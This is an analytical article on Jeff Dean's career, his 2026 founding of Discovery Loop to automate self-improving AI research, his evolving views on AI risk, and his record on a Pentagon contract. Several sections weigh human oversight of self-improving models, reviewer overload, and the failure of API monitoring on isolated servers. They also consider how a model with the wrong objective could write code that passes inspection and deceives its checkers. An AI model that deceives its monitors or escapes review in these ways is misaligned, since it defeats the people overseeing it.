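The multimodal models became Gemini, which combined ideas from Brain and DeepMind. Dean led the technical work with Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, and later Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the Transformer. In February 2025, the host of the Dwarkesh Podcast introduced Dean and Shazeer as two of Gemini's co-leads. In the interview, Dean described his plan for Pathways, in which advances in hardware and algorithms would reinforce each other. The plan continued his earlier work on DistBelief and the TPU. Because so many people worked on Gemini, it is hard to separate Dean's own contribution from theirs.

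The project succeeded for a time. Gemini 3 outperformed its rivals in late 2025, and OpenAI declared its own code red. That December, Dean told Hemmadi (2025) that the movement of top researchers between companies was not slowing Google's progress.

Google did worse in 2026. In one week in June, Shazeer left for OpenAI and John Jumper, who had shared a Nobel prize for DeepMind's work on proteins, left for Anthropic. Google had promised to release Gemini 3.5 Pro that month, but it missed that date and another in mid-July, and still had not released the model in early August. Its best available model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, ranked behind models from Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI, Meta and one or two Chinese laboratories on an index by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis.

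Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google had neglected its models' coding ability. One of them said the company had been too preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. They did not single out Dean, but he was one of the people in charge of Gemini's technical direction, so he presumably shares some responsibility. A Google spokesperson acknowledged that the company had to improve in coding and said its teams were focused on this.

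### 5 August 2026

On 5 August Google announced that Hassabis was giving up the chief executive's post at Google DeepMind. He became the unit's chair and chief scientist of the parent company, Alphabet, and continued to run its drug-discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over the daily work as a senior vice president under Pichai. Dean left the same day to start Discovery Loop with three colleagues:

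- **Sanjay Ghemawat**, his collaborator since the early years of Google
- **Oriol Vinyals**, his fellow lead on Gemini
- **Quoc Le**, first author of the cat experiment paper

Shazeer was already at OpenAI, so Gemini had lost all three of its technical co-leads in about two months. Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* that Alphabet's shares fell around 5% that day.

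Pichai wrote in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, which contains memos by him and Hassabis, that Dean "is at a moment where he wants to try something new". Dean told the New York Times that outside a public company his team might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* interpreted this as more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries. Hassabis wanted time for the larger questions around artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with the full range of human mental abilities, which he believed was close. A Google spokesperson said that Dean's and Hassabis's moves were unconnected, according to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026).

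Much of the press coverage treated them as one event and a sign of decline. Axios cited delayed models, the loss of researchers and employees' anger about a Pentagon contract. Engineers told Nolan anonymously that power was moving from DeepMind's London office to Google's California headquarters, which Google denied. These accounts of DeepMind's problems are plausible, but they are mostly about Hassabis and his successor, and none of the engineers claimed to know why Dean had left.

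The venture capitalist Jacobs wrote in *Radical Reads* that week that Dean's team had presented its plans to his firm "just a few weeks back". This suggests Dean had decided to leave, or nearly decided, before the announcement about Hassabis. He may still have been frustrated with Google, because Gemini 3.5 Pro was already late by then.

### Discovery Loop's plan

Discovery Loop's website describes much research as a repeated cycle in which a scientist proposes an experiment, sets it up and runs it, examines the results, and uses them to choose the next one. The company wants AI to carry out the whole cycle and to run thousands of experiments in parallel. It will begin with machine-learning research, using the system to improve its own models, software and infrastructure before moving to other fields. Later targets include medicines, solar energy and clean water, from a list of fourteen engineering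 challenges drawn up by the US National Academy of Engineering.

The first stage is a form of recursive self-improvement, in which AI does research that improves the company's AI, and the improved AI does the next round. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) places Discovery Loop among several such efforts, including those of a team at OpenAI and the start-up Recursive Superintelligence.

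The company believes its method can work on any problem in science and engineering with "measurable outcomes". That condition explains why machine learning comes first. A program can train a small network and score it within hours, without a laboratory or patients. A new medicine needs trials that take years, and running more computer experiments in parallel doesn't shorten them.

A measurable outcome can also be the wrong one, and an automated system that runs thousands of experiments against it will get very good at scoring well without necessarily producing better results. Critics of AlphaChip, which the website lists among the founders' achievements, had objected that the score it learned from was a poor guide to the finished chip.

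### Money, staff and governance

In December the company closed a first funding round of $1.2 billion, Dean announced in *Our Seed Round* (2026). Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital and Alphabet took part. More than 200 individuals also invested, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yann LeCun and the biochemist Jennifer Doudna. According to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026), the company did not disclose a valuation and has not defined its commercial plans beyond showing early results to a few companies.

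Pichai described Google as a founding investor in the new company and its cloud partner, and said the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems. In their announcements, neither he nor Dean gave the size of Alphabet's stake. The new company will probably spend some of the money on computing from Google.

Discovery Loop had 43 employees by 2 December and had raised about $28 million per employee. Dean wrote that thousands of people applied within a day of the launch and that the founders held more than 400 in-person interviews, mostly at a café because they had no office yet. Radical Ventures says the team is in Palo Alto, California. The company has built its own tools for storing code, scheduling jobs on its computers and writing software with AI.

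Dean reported more than 5,000 "automated improvement loops", in which AI agents work on the company's models and infrastructure. That number is hard to interpret without knowing how many loops produced an improvement. Google's neural architecture search had run three times as many trials years earlier, although an agent that rewrites software does more varied work. Dean also said the company's productivity per person was at least ten times what the team had seen elsewhere, "based on various metrics". He named neither the metrics nor the organisations he was comparing it with, so this figure is weak evidence so far.

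Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. This gives its directors some room to put that purpose ahead of profit, which fits what Dean told the New York Times. But the mission in his launch announcement is to automate machine learning, science and engineering to speed up discovery. If the mission is worded similarly in the charter, the charter gives the directors little reason to slow down.

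The company set out no safety policy on its website at launch or in Dean's December post, and it did not explain in either place whether a person has to approve the changes its agents propose. It may have internal rules on both, but its legal form does not require any.

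## Dean's public position on AI risk and military use, 2016 to 2026

Dean has publicly answered questions about AI risk since at least 2016, usually in a few sentences. His best-known remark, which is also his earliest, makes him sound more dismissive than he was, or at least than he later became.

### Early answers, 2016 to 2018

On 11 August 2016, members of Google Brain answered questions on Reddit. Dean wrote that he was not personally worried about an AI apocalypse, which he considered "a completely made-up fear". He was concerned about the lack of diversity in AI research and in computer science generally. The technology site Recode quoted both remarks in an article reposted by The Lowdown Blog (2016), and concluded that the apocalypse was not an issue at all for Dean.

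Dean also told the Reddit users that he had a second concern, "AI safety and policy", according to Information Age's *Why AI needs diversity*. So he took some risks from AI seriously while rejecting the catastrophic one. Only Dean made the remark about the apocalypse. Greg Corrado, for example, wrote about medicine and how much data machine learning needs.

Seven weeks before the Reddit session, *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* (Olah, 2016) announced *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by scientists at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. Olah complained that most earlier discussion of AI safety had been hypothetical and speculative, and wanted to ground it in real machine-learning research. One of the paper's problems was how to supervise a system when it is impractical for people to check everything it does. Dean's later argument about safety depends heavily on solving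 this problem.

In *Architects of Intelligence*, a book of interviews with AI researchers, Ford (2018) asked Dean which risks people should be concerned about. Dean first raised jobs, because computers could now do many things that nobody could automate four or five years earlier. He wanted governments to help people learn new skills, and had discussed the issue in 2016 on a White House committee of about 20 machine-learning specialists and 20 economists. He added that he was "not as worried about the Nick Bostrom superintelligence aspect". Bostrom, a philosopher, argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that an AI far more capable than humans could pursue goals incompatible with human survival, and that people might be unable to stop it.

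"Not as worried" is milder than "made-up", but Dean's reason does not really answer Bostrom. He told Ford that researchers can shape how society uses machine learning, and that the results will be fantastic as long as they make good choices. Bostrom had asked whether people would still have any choices once a superintelligent system existed. Someone who believes superintelligence is very far away can reasonably set that question aside, but Dean did not make that argument in his answer.

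Dean was open to regulation if experts in the field informed it, but thought knee-jerk rules would probably not help. On AGI, he said that Google had to proceed ethically, and cited the AI principles it had published that year as a sign of how much thought it was giving the issue. He specifically mentioned that the principles set out what Google would not do, a list that included weapons.

### The 2023 statement on extinction

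In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* expressed the catastrophic view in one sentence, which begins, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", and compares the risk to pandemics and nuclear war. Dean almost certainly did not sign it. His name is not among the hundreds that the site displayed in October 2024. The site does not display every signature at once, but it lists many of the best-known signatories near the top, where he would have belonged.

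Google let its senior people sign. Demis Hassabis signed, as did James Manyika, who had just taken over Google Research, and Marian Croak, who ran its centre for responsible AI. Geoffrey Hinton, who had helped to lead Google Brain, is first on the list. Dean had signed a pledge about weapons in 2018, so he did not avoid public statements on principle.

Dean may have disagreed with the sentence, or perhaps nobody asked him to sign it, so his missing signature is weak evidence of what he believed. It is consistent with what he had said until then, including in December 2022, when he defended Google's caution over chatbots by citing the company's reputation.

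### "Somewhere in the middle"

Dean gave his fullest argument in February 2025 in *Jeff Dean & Noam Shazeer*, Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview with the two men. Patel described a feedback loop in which each Gemini model helps build the next. He suggested that if the loop were fast enough, the two years between Gemini 4 and Gemini 5 could be the most important in human history.

Dean expected rapid progress too. A current model, in his example, could break a simple task into 10 pieces and succeed 80% of the time. Two or three generations later, a model might break a much larger task into 100 or 1,000 pieces and succeed 90% of the time. This is a bigger jump than it sounds. If one failed piece ruins the whole task, and the pieces fail independently, the success rate for each piece has to rise from

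0.80^(1/10) ≈ 0.978

to

0.90^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.9999

In other words, the model goes from one failure in about 45 pieces to one in about 9,500.

The dangers Dean himself raised were misinformation and automated hacking. Patel replied that a company can fix that sort of mistake in the next version, and that he was more worried about a model that starts the feedback loop while pursuing an objective its builders did not intend. The loop might end with millions of copies of a programmer as good as Dean, all with the wrong objective, which would be much harder to undo.

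Dean then described two extreme views, one that AI will overwhelm humanity and the other that there is nothing to worry about. He placed himself "somewhere in the middle", and objected that both extremes tend to treat AI's development as something that people simply let happen. He referred to a paper he had co-written, *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024), which argues that people who work on AI should deliberately direct it towards the common good. In the interview, he said he wanted benefits mainly in education and healthcare, and wanted to use policy and technical safeguards to steer away from a future in which "the computer will take over".

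In 2016 Dean had called the apocalypse made-up, but he now treated a takeover by computers as an outcome that engineers have to prevent. He still sounded confident that they could. He called safety an engineering problem and compared it to aircraft software, which has a good record despite the risks because its developers are so rigorous.

### How far the objections hold

Patel objected that nobody puts a Boeing 737 in a box with a lot of computing power and gets version 1,000 back a few years later. Aircraft engineers test a design that stays the same until they decide to change it. Another difference, which Patel did not mention, is that engineers can check aircraft software line by line against a written specification. A neural network's rules come from training instead of being written by a person, so its developers have much less to check it against.

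Responding to the point about the 737, Shazeer argued that analysing text is easier than generating it, so language models should be able to find what is dangerous in other models' output. Patel answered that AI would eventually write much of the checking system as well. He asked what Dean and Shazeer would want to know for certain before they let Gemini 4 help with AI research.

Dean's answer was human oversight, and it works roughly like this:

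1. The AI explores ideas for better algorithms and runs experiments on them.
2. People look at the results.
3. People decide whether a change goes into the core code.

Dean was willing to let a system "kind of self-improve with human oversight", but not without anyone watching what it was doing. He added that this was not an easy problem.

This is a decent reply to the 737 objection. If a person has to approve every change, the system is not redesigning itself in the way Patel feared, and the loop can go only as fast as the people in it. But the safeguard works only if the reviewers understand what they are approving. As models improve, their proposals will get longer, more numerous and harder to follow, and a company that reviews each one carefully will fall behind a competitor that doesn't. Dean did not say what the reviewers should do then. Patel had also asked for a test that a model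 would have to pass first, and Dean did not name one.

Shazeer returned to his argument that recognising something is easier than producing it, even for humans. This is often true, as checking a finished crossword takes far less time than solving it. The argument is less reassuring if the model is trying to deceive its checkers, because it then writes its code to pass inspection, and a checking model with similar training may have the same fault. Shazeer's argument works best for unintentional mistakes, but he was responding to a scenario in which the model had the wrong objective.

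Dean offered one more safeguard, which is to let people reach a model only through an app or an API (a connection that lets outside software send it requests). The developer can then see how they use the model and limit what it does. This helps against customers who want to commit fraud or write malware, but it does much less about the feedback loop, which would happen inside the company, among systems its own researchers run.

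Patel asked the two men to imagine a million evil Jeff Deans. Dean joked, "Where do we get the training data?" Patel's question deserved a longer answer.

### Junior engineers and Discovery Loop

Later in 2025, at the investment firm Sequoia's AI Ascent event, Dean predicted that AI would be working at the level of a junior engineer within a year, according to Sequoia Capital's *LIVE*.

Dean's forecast was about right. By late 2026 the best AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, which is beyond what most companies expect of a new graduate. Whether the agents matched a junior engineer by his deadline depends on what "junior engineer" means. If it means someone who can complete a clearly described programming task, the forecast looks good and possibly too cautious. But a junior engineer also asks what the manager actually wanted, remembers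 last month's mistakes and gradually needs less supervision, and these abilities are harder to measure.

The forecast also makes human oversight more urgent. In 2025 Dean could describe AI that explored research ideas as fairly new. A year later he founded Discovery Loop, which plans to use AI to improve its own models before moving on to other sciences.

The plan does not necessarily contradict what he told Patel. Discovery Loop could run thousands of experiments automatically and still have a person decide which results to use. In early December, about four months after its launch, the company reported more than 5,000 automated loops and 43 employees. If the 5,000 is a running total and each loop produces one proposal, that is about 116 proposals per employee, or one or two per working day. The current staff could review that many, at least if the proposals are short.

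Human review will get harder as the company grows. Its selling point is that AI can run far more experiments than people can, so the number of results should grow much faster than the staff. Sooner or later, the reviewers will have to look at a sample or rely on summaries written by another AI. Dean might consider either of these human oversight, but both are weaker than what he described in 2025. The company did not say which changes a person has to approve. That is the obvious question to ask Dean, because he set the condition himself and now runs a company where he can apply it.

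### The weapons pledge and the Pentagon

Dean has also supported human control over the decision to kill. In 2018 he signed a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human intervention. Signers promised to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of such weapons. More than 5,000 people signed, including Hassabis, and DeepMind signed as an organisation.

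Google's 2018 AI principles ruled out weapons designed mainly to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms. Dean praised the principles that year for what they excluded. The company removed the bans on such weapons and surveillance on 4 February 2025, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote. That month, in the interview with Patel, Dean called Google's principles "a pretty nice framework", though he was talking about the release of AI systems in general and may have recorded the interview before the change.

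The pledge became a practical matter in February 2026, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic drop its contract's limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance and accept "all lawful use" of its models. Dean posted publicly against mass surveillance that month. About 250 employees of Google DeepMind and Google Research then sent him a letter, reported by the New York Times, asking him to do everything in his power to stop any Google deal that breached either of those limits. The letter's request on surveillance covered only Americans, although many signers objected to warrantless surveillance of anyone.

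Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, had organised the letter. He chose Dean because he thought Google could replace a hundred ordinary engineers more easily than its chief scientist.

In March the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. Dean signed an amicus brief, an outside party's argument to a court, in which AI professionals from competing companies defended Anthropic's concerns as legitimate. Eighteen people from Google DeepMind signed it. Microsoft filed a brief of its own, but Google did not. According to the New York Times, the signatures of Google employees made some officials more reluctant to rely on the company, because they feared it might later back out of a deal. This effect lasted a few weeks at most.

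On 17 March Turner had lunch with Dean and brought a 25-page proposal. It would have required human control over each use of force and banned the use of AI to profile people not already under investigation. The chief scientist would have chosen a panel of seven senior employees to advise on contracts. An annual internal report would have disclosed each time management overruled the panel. Turner suggested that Dean lead the panel, but by Turner's account, Dean did not take up the idea. Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private.

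In late April, Google signed a classified deal that lets the Pentagon use the company's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract includes a statement that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions, and it must help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. Turner considers the "should not" wording unenforceable, which seems right, since the government decides how to use the product and Google can't refuse.

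The deal also weakens Dean's argument about interfaces. Google's management defended it partly by saying that the military would only get access through an API. Turner guesses that a classified version runs on isolated government servers, where Google could not see the requests. If so, the API would give Google none of the control that Dean had described to Patel.

### Turner's criticism

Turner resigned over the deal and published his account that summer. He credits Dean as the only Google executive to act publicly. However, he believes Dean could have stopped the deal by threatening to leave, but did not make that threat. He also argues that staying at Google broke the pledge, since Dean was still building AI for a company that supplied it to a military interested in autonomous weapons. In his view, an honest signer had to explain why staying was consistent with the pledge, openly give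 up the pledge, or quit.

Turner infers, but doesn't know, that Dean made no threat. He thinks the contract would have included at least one binding limit if Dean had taken a firm stand. The inference is plausible but not very strong, because Sundar Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Turner himself had warned colleagues that Google was likely to give in because of its many government contracts and its antitrust cases, and those pressures would have existed whatever Dean said.

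Dean left with three colleagues in August, and Google carried on and invested in his new company. This also suggests that Turner overestimated Dean's leverage, though it is an imperfect test because a resignation in protest would have hurt Google more, especially if others had followed him.

The complaint about the pledge is harder to dismiss. Dean had promised not to "support" the development of autonomous weapons, and Google had given up its power to refuse that use. He could have argued that the pledge covered only building such weapons, which is different from selling a general-purpose model to an army. Explaining his position publicly would have been a small sacrifice compared with resigning.

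Dean does not appear to have answered Turner. He left Google about three months after the deal. The decisions he described to the New York Times as not purely financial could include decisions about military customers, but he did not publicly connect his departure with the Pentagon.
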